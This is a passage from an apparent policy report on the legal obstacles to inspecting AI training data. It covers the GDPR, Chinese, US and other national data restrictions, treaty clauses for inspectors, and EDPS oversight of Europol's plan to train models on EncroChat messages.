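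The judgment also affects what the laboratory tells people when it collects their data. The SRB had to name Deloitte as a possible recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, because the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. A laboratory that expects regular inspections should therefore mention the safety body in its privacy notice. Public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry do not count as "recipients", but a body making routine checks probably does.

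A safety body cannot always avoid data-protection law by testing a model instead of reading its training data. Gilbert + Tobin's *Training and deploying AI within the GDPR framework* discusses Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a model can output patients' details, a test that makes it do so also processes personal data.

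### A legal basis for disclosure and reading

If the laboratory and the safety body are separate organisations, the laboratory needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to disclose the data, and the safety body needs its own to read it.

A laboratory can rely on Article 6(1)(c) when it has a legal obligation to disclose. A formal demand under Article 74 of the AI Act would create one. The obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so neither a contractual promise to inspectors nor an order from a foreign government is enough.

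Article 6(1)(e) covers tasks carried out in the public interest or under official authority, and suits a safety body that is a public agency. EU or national law must set out the task. For a body created by treaty, the safest course would be for member states to pass implementing laws that describe the inspections.

The remaining possible legal basis is Article 6(1)(f), on legitimate interests, which suits a laboratory's own safety department or a private auditor. The organisation must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. Preventing a model from leaking secrets or obeying an attacker is clearly a legitimate interest, so most disputes would be about whether the organisation needs the data and whether people's rights outweigh its interest. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their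 official tasks.

A laboratory could avoid some data-protection obstacles by hiring outside inspectors as its "processor", the GDPR's term for a contractor that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf. The inspectors would then work under the laboratory's legal basis for using the data. But a processor may act only on its client's instructions, so the laboratory would decide what the inspectors could look at. This is a serious weakness if the inspection is meant to be independent, though it is acceptable if the laboratory only wants technical help.

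### Sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sex life and certain other matters, unless one of its exceptions applies. An inspector needs such an exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6. The main candidates for a safety inspection are substantial public interest, public health and scientific research, all of which depend on EU or national law. Explicit consent is another exception, but nobody could collect it from everyone whose data is in a web crawl.

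Article 9 has a wide scope because ordinary text can reveal sensitive facts. Korff (2024) quotes a test from the EDPB's draft guidance, based on whether someone could objectively infer sensitive information from the data, whatever the organisation intends. He considered even this test not clear enough for data scraped from the internet. A photograph of a congregation or a post about a hospital visit could meet it, and a large crawl contains many of both.

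The EDPB has proposed a partial answer in its draft guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping for generative AI. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that sensitive data a developer collects incidentally may fall outside the strict prohibition if the processing resembles that of a search engine, the developer did not mean to collect such data, it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the data would turn up, and the developer takes measures against spreading it. An inspector who searches a crawl for planted trigger phrases could make a similar argument, but one who searches for medical details to check whether the developer's filters removed them would be looking for sensitive data on purpose and would need one of the ordinary exceptions.

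### Purpose and necessity

Under the GDPR, personal data collected for one purpose can be used for another only if the two are compatible, the person consents, or a suitable law allows it. To judge compatibility, the laboratory considers the link between the purposes, the context in which it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences for people, and the safeguards. Checking a model is closely linked to training it, but less closely to the medical treatment for which a hospital first wrote its records. The GDPR treats scientific research more favourably, though a routine inspection may not qualify as research.

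The data must also be limited to what is necessary for the purpose, so the choice between inspecting records and inspecting raw data is partly a legal one. An inspector who wants to know only which hospital supplied a dataset, and on what terms, does not need to open a patient's file if a provenance record reliably shows this. The record is much weaker evidence of whether names remain in the text, and the laboratory can't refuse an inspection of the text merely because the names are recorded as removed. An inspector who explains why the record is insufficient is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who asks for everything.

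Necessity also limits how long the laboratory can keep data. Once training ends, it may have no reason to keep the hospital records except for a future inspection. A law or founding agreement that sets a retention period for safety checks would give it a reason to keep them.

### Transfers to an international organisation

Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data to international organisations and to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The GDPR's definition of an international organisation includes any body that two or more countries set up by agreement. A hospital in Heidelberg that gave patient records to a joint laboratory founded by treaty would therefore be making an international transfer, even if the laboratory's offices were also in Heidelberg.

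By contrast, the GDPR would probably apply directly to EFAI, the planned European laboratory, because the Commission creates each European Digital Infrastructure Consortium by a decision under EU law. Disclosures to EFAI within the EU would then not be transfers.

An inspector's nationality makes no difference under these rules. No transfer occurs when a Canadian employee of an EU laboratory reads files at its premises, but one does occur when a Canadian government official in Ottawa is given access to the same files.

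| Route | What it requires | Usefulness for a joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision (Article 45) | The Commission finds that protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's | Simplest for regular inspections, but slow to obtain |
| Binding agreement between public bodies (Article 46(2)(a)) | Enforceable rights and effective remedies for individuals | The founders could include it in the treaty |
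| Administrative arrangement between public bodies (Article 46(3)(b)) | Similar rights, and authorisation from a data-protection authority | Suits cooperation between existing agencies |
| Standard contractual clauses (Article 46(2)(c)) | The recipient accepts the clauses on audits, liability and courts | Difficult for an organisation with legal immunity |
| Derogations (Article 49) | A specific justification, such as important reasons of public interest | Suits an urgent case better than routine access |

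In 2025 the Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, so a laboratory created by treaty could in principle receive one too. An adequacy decision for a country may cover only some of its organisations. The US decision covers only companies that join a certification scheme, and the Canadian decision covers only organisations subject to Canada's private-sector privacy law, so neither would cover a government safety institute.

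The public-interest derogation could cover AI safety only if EU or member-state law recognises that interest. A foreign government's concern about a model is not enough. The EDPB also interprets the derogations narrowly, so that they don't become the normal way to send data. They could justify sending a few records to an expert during an emergency, but a permanent inspection programme needs an agreement.

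A treaty organisation also has immunity from lawsuits, and the authorities commonly need permission to enter its premises. A patient whose record leaked might have nobody to sue, and a data-protection authority might be unable to investigate, though it could still order the hospital to stop sending data. The hospital would bear the legal consequences of any failure at the laboratory, so it would have good reason to withhold its records.

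The founders could reduce this problem by waiving immunity for data-protection claims or by creating an independent tribunal that can award compensation. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*, a 1999 case about the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights treated whether claimants had a reasonable alternative remedy as an important factor in deciding if immunity was acceptable. The laboratory would also need a data-protection office that the safety body could not overrule. This would add another internal authority, but without it the safety body would be the only judge of its own use of patients' records.

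### The web crawl

Suppose the laboratory in the example is an EU consortium and its safety body is an internal department. The inspectors want to know whether someone planted poisoned pages in the web crawl.

The crawl is personal data in the inspectors' hands. It contains names and contact details, and replacing these would not change its status, because an inspector could paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original page. The Court of Justice also held in the SRB case that personal opinions are closely linked to the people who express them, which is relevant to the millions of forum posts in the crawl. The inspectors could rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR. For incidental sensitive data, they would have to argue that the EDPB's reasoning on search engines also applies to inspectors, which is plausible but uncertain while the guidelines are a draft.

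Scanning with software is easier to defend as necessary than human reading. As calculated earlier, even a random sample of a million documents would probably miss a few hundred poisoned ones among billions, so reading that many people's pages would be hard to justify. A program that scans the whole crawl for repeated strings, hidden text or suspicious clusters also processes personal data, but it shows far less of it to people and is more likely to find something.

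The inspectors may therefore scan the entire crawl with software and read the passages it flags, with enough surrounding text to understand them. They may also read a small random sample to measure how much the software misses. They should work on the laboratory's systems, mask names where possible, log their searches, and keep no full copy elsewhere. An outside public agency could do the same if a law assigned it this task. Without such a law, the laboratory could run the agency's program itself and return only counts and findings that identify nobody.

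### The hospital records

The inspectors want to know whether the model can repeat patients' details from the hospital records. The records are personal data for the health service, which can still identify the patients. Some are probably personal data for the inspectors too, because the remaining details may match a news report or a social media post. The inspectors cannot know in advance which records these are, so they should treat the whole dataset as personal data.

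A program can run most of the test without anyone reading the records. It gives the model the opening of each record, compares the model's continuation with the real text and counts close matches. The inspectors need to see only the matches, to judge whether they identify a person or merely repeat a standard medical phrase. If the program checked 100,000 records and found 40 matches, the inspectors would have no reason to read the other 99,960.

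Even this limited test needs an exception under Article 9. The search-engine reasoning does not provide one, because the laboratory obtained the health data deliberately. If national law allowed the laboratory to train on the records for research, the same law might cover tests of the resulting model. Otherwise the inspectors need a law that authorises the tests in the public interest and protects patients. Member states may add their own conditions for health data, so the inspectors also have to check the law of the state that supplied the records.

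If those conditions are met, a few named inspectors under a duty of secrecy may read the matching records inside the laboratory's or health service's secure system. They should take away statistics and descriptions, but no patient text. An official from a member state's ministry would need separate legal authority, even if that state helped to found the laboratory. Without a suitable law, nobody at the safety body should read the records, and the health service or the laboratory's authorised research staff would have to run the test and report the result.

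That fallback gives the safety body a number it cannot fully check. The body could supply the program and insert artificial patient records before training, to see whether the test detects them. This would reveal a faulty test, but might not reveal that someone had deliberately falsified the result.

### How regulators have used their powers

Article 58 of the GDPR gives data-protection authorities powers that most safety bodies lack. They can carry out audits, enter premises and obtain access to all personal data they need for their tasks. These powers cover a general-purpose model's pretraining corpus, which the AI Act does not expressly open to inspectors, and they apply during development, before a model reaches the market. However, an authority can use them only to enforce data-protection law, so it could not take a corpus for a safety body looking for dangerous biological content.

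The same article lets an authority prohibit processing, order the erasure of data, suspend transfers and impose fines. Under Opinion 28/2024, an authority could order the deletion of a dataset, or even of the model, if there was a serious breach during training. A safety body investigating the same model would want both preserved as evidence, so the two authorities would need to coordinate before anything was deleted.

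The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes audits whose subjects included the processing of health data, and lists the regulator's powers to ban processing and impose fines. The EDPS would oversee how the Commission's AI Office handled personal data in an inspection. Its supervision of the police agency Europol is a precedent for databases to which several states contribute. An EU consortium such as EFAI would normally answer to a national authority instead.

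Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters most for large technology companies, because many have their European headquarters in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Most of this work takes place outside formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily discuss products with the commission, and it recommends changes. Because these discussions happen before processing begins, the commission mainly sees plans and assessments.

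Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to figures it presented in May 2026. By its figures, AI accounted for 25 per cent of its engagement with the organisations it regulates, and generative AI for 79 per cent of that AI work. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies.

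These numbers measure contact with companies, not how often anyone examined a dataset. The commission also has stronger powers. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over the use of European users' posts to train Grok, X's chatbot, and X agreed to suspend that use. The commission's fines in 2025 totalled €530.77 million across all kinds of cases, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

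The UK regulator, now called the Information Commission, set out its expectations for generative AI developers on 8 October 2026. Jameson lists five topics: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, whether models contain personal data, and special category data (the legal term for sensitive data). Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten developers had made or promised changes. A developer can protect people by promising to improve its privacy notice or objection process without telling a safety body what is in its training data.

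### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. These amendments are separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in 2026. The original proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, and created an exception for sensitive data in AI training.

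In April 2026 a Council draft rejected the new provision on legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the negotiating position that member states agreed on 21 October includes it again. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also mentions a new definition of scientific research and more safeguards for the use of sensitive data.

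None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the GDPR and privacy rules for electronic communications.

The legitimate-interests provision would make it easier for a laboratory to justify training and probably its own safety checks. It would do little for a public safety body, which cannot rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks. On sensitive data, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed in a note that the exception be limited to "incidental and residual" processing. The limited exception would help with the web crawl but not with the hospital records. A broad definition of scientific research might help with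 both, if it covered experiments on how training data affects a model.

noyb's *AI*, published by an Austrian privacy group, objects that the Council's text would make companies' commercial interests prevail over people's rights in almost any AI project. If that criticism is right, the amendments could produce an odd result, with developers free to train on personal data while the public bodies checking them still needed a specific law to read it.

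### Whether the GDPR blocks inspection

A laboratory's lawyers can make a reasonable case that the GDPR blocks an outside inspection. The safety body may have no statutory powers, the data may include health information, and a treaty organisation may have no approved way to receive the data. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while refusing an inspector with no legal powers may carry no penalty. The breadth of the law also makes laboratories more cautious. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises an enforcement culture that resists meaningful limits on what counts as personal data.

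The GDPR sets conditions on inspecting personal data but does not generally forbid it. It provides a legal basis for public tasks, exceptions for sensitive data and several routes for transfers. Regulators can examine personal data under the GDPR itself, and the AI Act requires some developers to open datasets that will often contain it. Refusing an inspection may still be correct if a laboratory's founders never gave its safety body the necessary legal authority.

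Some privacy advocates would resist giving that authority too freely. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, who argues that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions. He objects to the AI Act's exemptions for national security and for testing before release, and to provisions that relax the rules on sensitive data. His concern about weakening those rules applies to inspectors as well as developers, since a safety body with a permanent copy of everyone's data would itself be a privacy risk. But his objection to the exemptions supports more oversight during development, which would be difficult if inspectors could never see the data.

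A law for the joint laboratory could address most of these concerns by naming the safety body, defining the checks it may make and requiring it to use software or masked samples before reading identifiable records. The law should also set retention periods and give people a remedy that immunity cannot block. The founders would have to agree on it before the first hospital sends its records, because a later law might not cover data that the laboratory already collected under narrower promises to patients.

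## National laws that restrict who may see a state's data

States restrict access to data for reasons unrelated to the people it describes, such as national security or control over a valuable national resource. Besides the storage rules, export controls, classification and originator control mentioned earlier, some laws forbid giving data to foreign courts or regulators. Few of these laws were written with an international safety body in mind, so how they apply to one often depends on how they define "foreign", "authority" or "person".

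### China's ban on giving data to foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in the country to give data stored in mainland China to "the justice or law enforcement institutions of foreign countries" without official approval. The quotation is from *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The ban applies even to harmless data. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which would include a provenance record kept in Shanghai. A foreign regulator therefore can't avoid Article 36 by asking for provenance records instead of the raw data.

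Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal data in almost the same words (Prighter, *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*). Both articles require Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

Neither article defines "law enforcement institution". Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, thought the term could cover any part of the US executive branch, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. On that reading, the EU's AI Office would be a law enforcement institution, because it can fine companies. A safety body that only advises a joint laboratory probably would not be one. If China were a founding member, the body could also argue that it does not belong to a foreign country. That argument would be weaker if the body passed its findings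 to regulators in other member states.

A body that is not covered by Article 36 still has to comply with China's data export rules. The Data Security Law requires regions and ministries to list "important data", whose loss or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Data on matters such as the most vital parts of the economy falls into a stricter category called core data. Important data generally needs a government security assessment before it leaves the country. Chinese regulators count remote viewing from abroad as an export, so an inspector could need an assessment to read the data from Geneva but would not need one to read it in Beijing.

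Operators of critical infrastructure and companies holding more than a set amount of personal data must store that data in China, according to China Justice Observer, a legal information site. Among the exemptions, Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, lists personal data that was collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, provided nobody added Chinese personal data or important data. A laboratory could therefore process other members' personal data in a Chinese data centre and still send it abroad afterwards, as long as it kept the datasets separate.

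A company that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious, and can lose its business licence. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) describes an investigation, begun before the law took effect, that partly concerned data a large Chinese technology company had given to foreign authorities. Officials had the company's apps removed from Chinese app stores during the investigation. A Chinese laboratory partner would therefore have good reason to refuse an inspector whose status was uncertain.

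### The US rule on bulk personal data

The US restricts a narrower class of data, but its rule also applies to private recipients. The Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025 (*Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, Federal Register, 2025). It restricts deals that give "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or people and companies linked to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. Data counts as bulk when it includes, for example, health data on more than 10,000 people or genomic data on more than 100.

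Unlike the GDPR, the rule covers anonymised data as well as pseudonymised and encrypted data. It excludes material that is already lawfully and widely available to the public, so most of a web crawl would be outside it.

Whether an inspector is a "covered person" depends mainly on residence and employer. A Russian citizen who lives in France and works for the safety body is not covered. An official on loan to the body from a Chinese ministry is covered if the ministry still employs her. The body itself would be covered if it were headquartered in a country of concern, or if such countries owned at least half of it. International organisations normally have members rather than owners, so a body in Geneva that has China as a member would probably not be covered, though the rule does not address this case.

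The rule treats anyone physically in the US as a US person, even a visitor from a covered company. A Chinese official who could not read the data from Beijing could therefore probably read it at a laboratory in California. She could not take a copy home, because the rule prohibits using a visit to evade it.

The restrictions also depend on the type of deal. The rule prohibits "data brokerage" with covered persons, including selling data or licensing access to it. It allows a US company to employ a covered person if the company meets federal security requirements, except where the job gives access to bulk genomic and similar biological data. The rule covers a researcher who accepts a Chinese university's grant on condition of sharing the data, but not two researchers who exchange data without payment while writing a paper. An unpaid inspection looks more like the joint paper, but if members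 paid subscriptions in return for access to the laboratory's data, it would look more like the grant.

A US hospital that licensed records to a laboratory abroad would also need a contract term forbidding the laboratory from selling or licensing them to covered persons. The hospital must report any breach of that term within 14 days of learning of it.

The rule can also restrict access to a finished model. In one of its examples, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, which the chatbot can reproduce when prompted. The rule prohibits the company from licensing the chatbot to its Chinese parent, because the parent could use it to obtain the training data. A safety body with a covered person on its staff might therefore have trouble testing a model for leaks, even if it never asked for the dataset.

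Several exemptions could help. One covers the official business of the US government, including work under its grants and contracts. Another covers transactions required or authorised by federal law or by an international agreement to which the US is a party. The rule gives a non-exhaustive list of 15 such agreements, including the International Health Regulations and parts of the World Health Organization's constitution. A treaty that founded the laboratory and expressly authorised inspections should qualify if the US joined it.

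The rule already exempts some disclosures to foreign regulators. A US bank with a branch in a country of concern may respond to that country's financial regulator, and a drug company may submit de-identified patient data to get a medicine approved. The rule has no equivalent exemption for AI regulators. Without a treaty, the parties to a prohibited inspection could apply for a specific licence under a provision that CustomsMobile reproduces. They would have to describe the types and volumes of data and identify everyone involved.

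Enforcement has been limited, according to the National Law Review, but the maximum penalties are 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A laboratory's lawyers would probably advise it to follow the rule closely even if nobody had prosecuted a comparable case.

### US controls on technical data

US arms-export rules are the clearest example of a law that treats international bodies as foreign. They control technical data, which is information needed to design, make, use or repair items on a list of military goods that includes some chemical and biological agents. *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), includes "international organizations" in its definition of a foreign person, with no exception for organisations that the US belongs to. A joint laboratory's safety body would therefore be a foreign person if it were an international organisation,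 even if it had an office in Washington.

According to the eCFR, a US person needs a licence for any "oral, visual or documentary disclosure" of technical data to a foreign person, unless an exemption applies. This would include letting a foreign person read the data over someone's shoulder. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56* also lists using a password or key to give a foreign person access to unencrypted data. The body could store a properly encrypted copy but would need authorisation to open it.

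US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a French inspector with a green card could read the data, as an American could. But either would need a licence before explaining it to foreign colleagues. Separate US controls on civilian technology with military uses work similarly, and treat showing such technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's country. Both sets of rules generally exclude published information.

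### Classification and originator control

Access to classified data also depends on a check of the individual reader. Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classified information, requires each reader to have a favourable security assessment, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know". The government decides whether an inspector needs to know what is in a dataset, even if the need seems obvious. Anyone who summarises a classified document must carry its markings over to the summary. A provenance record that describes a classified dataset in any detail may therefore be classified too, in which case the safety body would face the same restrictions on seeing the record as on seeing the data.

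Originator control is written into legal texts as well as being a custom between intelligence services. A 1997 agreement among NATO members forbids them to disclose information classified under it to non-members without the originator's consent. The security rules of the Council of the EU similarly require the originator's written consent before the Council's staff release another party's classified information to an outside state or organisation. Both rules apply regardless of whether the recipient is trustworthy or has a good reason to ask.

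A safety body inside the laboratory's legal structure might count as part of the original recipient, as it could under a publisher's licence. A separate body would need its own consent from every originator. If a dataset combined reports from six states, one refusal could block access to the whole dataset unless the laboratory had stored each state's reports separately.

### Legal-deposit collections

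National libraries hold large collections that outsiders can't copy, even though no ministry regards them as secret. In the UK, publishers must deposit their works with six libraries. *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* let readers see deposited electronic works only on library-controlled terminals on the library's premises, and each library may show a given work on only one terminal at a time. Readers must wait at least seven days after an online work arrives. Copyright owners can ask for an embargo of up to three years, which the library must grant if letting people read the work would unreasonably harm their interests.

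A foreign inspector can use a library terminal like any other reader. Cambridge University Libraries' *Electronic Legal Deposit* forbids readers to download material, take screenshots or photograph the screen, so an inspector can check a particular article but not search a million of them. A library may supply copies for court proceedings or a statutory inquiry, but this exception does not cover a routine inspection by an international body.

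The six libraries may transfer works to each other and use them for their own non-commercial research. One of them is Trinity College Dublin, so the rules restrict access to named institutions, not to British territory. A library could perhaps run a safety body's search program as part of its own research and report the results. The same rules make it hard for a laboratory to train on the collection, so if these works appear in its corpus, an inspector should first ask how they got there.

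Access to books can be restricted even after their copyright has expired. Open Future (2026), a European policy organisation, estimates that Europe's national libraries have digitised millions of public-domain books, often with Google. Most are unavailable for bulk use, partly because the digitisation agreements restrict it. An inspector would need to read those agreements as well as the law.

### What multi-country projects have done

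Multi-country projects have mostly dealt with these restrictions by choosing data that has few of them. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, is building open language models. *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first catalogue of candidate data, which had five datasets and about 110 terabytes of compressed text. To be included, a dataset had to be generally accessible, have clear terms and not explicitly restrict its modification or its use for training language models.

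The catalogue was first available on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, with copies planned in Spain and Italy. Every user of those systems can read it, so an inspector with an account would not need special permission or membership of the project. All five datasets were existing public collections, and none came from a national library's restricted holdings. Oepen and colleagues say the computing centres could add tighter access controls for particular datasets, but they did not expect their own catalogue to need them. According to OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*, the consortium also planned to publish the training texts for its mid-project model, with metadata, on 31 July 2026.

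Limiting training data to open text leaves developers with less of it. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents what was then the largest open pretraining dataset limited to uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text. It has about two trillion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), which draws on eight interviews with people from OpenEuroLLM and other European projects, reports that even research institutions routinely avoided the EU's exception for scientific data mining and relied on the more restrictive general exception. Projects that give up useful data because they are unsure of the law are unlikely to take on material covered by a state's secrecy rules.

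Latam-GPT has drawn more directly on national institutions. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project, whose sources include Peruvian library records, Colombian textbooks and court decisions from Buenos Aires, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. The project involves more than 75 institutions and data from 20 countries, according to the model card for LatamGPT 1.0.

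Some of these contributors seem to have accepted that their data would leave the country. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reports that CENIA developed a first version on Amazon's cloud. According to the model card, the corpus will also appear on Hugging Face, which would be possible only if the contributors allowed publication or CENIA left out any data they did not allow it to publish. CENIA released the model's weights first, on 1 June 2026, without a technical report, according to vgaraujov's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*.

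Publishing the corpus would still leave most of the model's training data unseen. CENIA built the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens of regional text, roughly 2 per cent of the amount Meta used for pretraining. An inspector with every contributor's consent still could not examine Meta's data, because Meta has not published it.

### The restricted technical reports

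The technical reports in the four-dataset example, which foreigners may not read, are much harder to inspect for dangerous content than anything in these projects. Suppose there are 2,000 unclassified reports and the supplying state's law resembles the US controls, so describing a report to a foreigner is as unlawful as showing it.

Two inspectors who are citizens of the supplying state could read the whole set in ten weeks at 20 reports a day each. They could grade each report on a scale that the state had approved in advance, for example 0 for nothing hazardous, 1 for hazards described in ordinary textbooks and 2 for dangerous steps that are not public. Their foreign colleagues would receive only the grades, which reveal little technical detail. The state might still object to grades broken down by subject, because the other members would learn from a cluster of 2s under "nerve agents"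 what it has been working on.

The colleagues could not check the grades themselves. The state could let one expert from another member country independently grade a random sample of perhaps 100 reports. If it refused, the laboratory could train two copies of a small model, one with the reports and one without, and give both the same test of hazardous knowledge. Foreign inspectors could see the scores but not the answers. A large difference in scores would be good evidence that the reports are dangerous, but a small one would be weaker evidence that they are safe, because a larger model might learn more from them.

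If the finished model can repeat passages from the reports, any foreign staff who use it may gain access to them, as in the US chatbot example. The supplying state must either accept that risk or restrict the model as well as the reports. If the state lets foreigners use the model freely, it has a weaker case for stopping foreign inspectors from testing it, although an inspector who tries to extract the reports will learn more than an ordinary user.

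If the state allows neither a second reader nor a model test, the safety body can rely only on the statements of two people whose own government supplied the data. That is not enough for reports that might help someone make a weapon, so the laboratory should leave those reports out of training.

### Treaty clauses for inspectors

The founders can deal with many of these restrictions in advance. China's bans and the US bulk-data rule both refer to treaties, so a clear authorisation in the founding agreement would help considerably. The wording below is illustrative.

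| Clause | Restriction it addresses | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Each member approves in advance the disclosure of training data to the safety body" | Bans on giving data to foreign authorities | National officials may still insist on approving each case |
| "Inspectors may examine restricted data on the supplying state's premises" | Storage inside the country | The state controls the building and the computers |
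| "A member may reject a named inspector, but must accept at least three" | Nationality limits and security clearance | The state can choose the inspectors it expects to be lenient |
| "The originator may remove technical details from a finding, but not the safety grade" | Originator control | Other members cannot see the reasons for the grade |
| "The laboratory shall not train on data that the safety body cannot inspect" | Refusals of any kind | The laboratory may lose useful data |

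Some of these ideas have precedents. Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, a state can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, as long as it stays available there for further examination. The state can also object to individual inspectors. US treaties with the UK and Australia let approved organisations share certain defence material, including technical data, without a separate licence each time. As with copyright, some members of an inspection treaty would also have to pass domestic laws to give it effect.

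The last clause in the table is the most useful because it does not require a state to reveal anything. If a state keeps its reports secret, the laboratory cannot train on them. The founders would have to apply the clause to every member, including the one that pays most of the budget.

A government could have sensible reasons to refuse inspectors access to its data. An inspector may work for a foreign intelligence service, and the state cannot take back what she has read. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had served on United Nations weapons-inspection teams in Iraq. The data may also reveal how the state collected it, or show that its own agencies broke the law. Officials may worry that one exception will lead other partners to ask for the same treatment. But a state could also give these reasons to hide poisoned data, and the safety body could not tell the difference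 from the explanation alone.

The laws give officials discretion, and their text doesn't show how often China approves requests under Article 36 or whether the US would license an AI inspection involving a covered person. Article 36 also sets no deadline for a decision, so the laboratory could finish training a model before the inspectors had permission to read the data.

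## Overseers who inspected data supplied by member states

Police forces and intelligence services have shared data across borders for decades, often under originator control, so the bodies that oversee them have had to work out whether they may read another country's data. Europol, the EU's police agency, is the closest case to a joint laboratory because it planned to train AI models on data from several member states. INTERPOL's oversight commission reads files supplied by police in almost every country. In Germany, a parliamentary committee tried to obtain a list that came from a single foreign partner, the United States.

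### Europol's plan to train models on EncroChat messages

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that were popular with criminal networks. French and Dutch police broke into its system in 2020, and Europol passed the messages on to investigators in other countries. Europol also kept copies of more than 60 million messages, according to Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025). Its analysts could not read them all, so the agency planned to train seven machine-learning models to flag suspicious conversations. It intended to run the models once over the whole dataset, according to a regulator's document quoted in Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*.

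The *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol* sets out what the regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), asked for. Europol first raised the project informally in October 2020, and two days later the EDPS asked which datasets and algorithms it would use. In November the EDPS widened its questions to all of Europol's data-science work on police data, including the projects under way and the safeguards. Europol asked for more time and said it was writing a new policy. Its final reply, in January 2021, gave few details of projects or safeguards. Europol had also dropped the policy, because it did not regard training a model as a separate kind of processing.

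Four days later Europol submitted a formal impact assessment, a document describing a project's risks to people and the measures against them. Computer Weekly reports that Europol had resisted doing so, arguing that its use of machine learning brought no new type of risk.

In its opinion of 5 March 2021, the EDPS found that the formal notification did not describe the processing at all. Europol had separately supplied a general description, but the EDPS could not tell from it how staff would bring a model to an acceptable accuracy, whether they would retrain it, or what they would do if some of the training data was wrong. Europol had argued that bias was less of a risk because it would start from ready-made models that had not been trained only on police data. The EDPS answered that this did not address any bias in Europol's own data. Europol also cited a face-matching model's 99.8 per cent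 accuracy on a public test set, but did not explain whether the figure held for different ages and ethnic groups.

Another gap was that Europol's system had no audit functions yet, so an inspector could have read all 60 million messages without learning which of them Europol had used. The EDPS asked Europol to ensure that its audit system could show which data it had used for training, validation and analysis.

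The EDPS concluded that it had too little information to judge whether Europol was complying with the law, and listed what was missing. It neither approved nor prohibited the project. Europol then stopped all training on personal data, according to its data protection officer's *DPO Annual Report 2021*. Solomon dates the halt to February, before the opinion. In June the agency adopted a policy after all, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021).

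### The September 2021 inspection

Ten EDPS inspectors visited Europol's headquarters in The Hague on 27 and 28 September 2021, after giving about ten weeks' notice. One team examined how Europol assessed risks, another how it had developed and tested the models, and a third how it handled police data. The mandate, as quoted by Europol, included interviews with the staff who selected training data and checks on where the models' output had gone. Before the visit, Europol pointed out that it was no longer training any models and asked whether the mandate meant it could start again. The EDPS replied that it first wanted to understand the safeguards.

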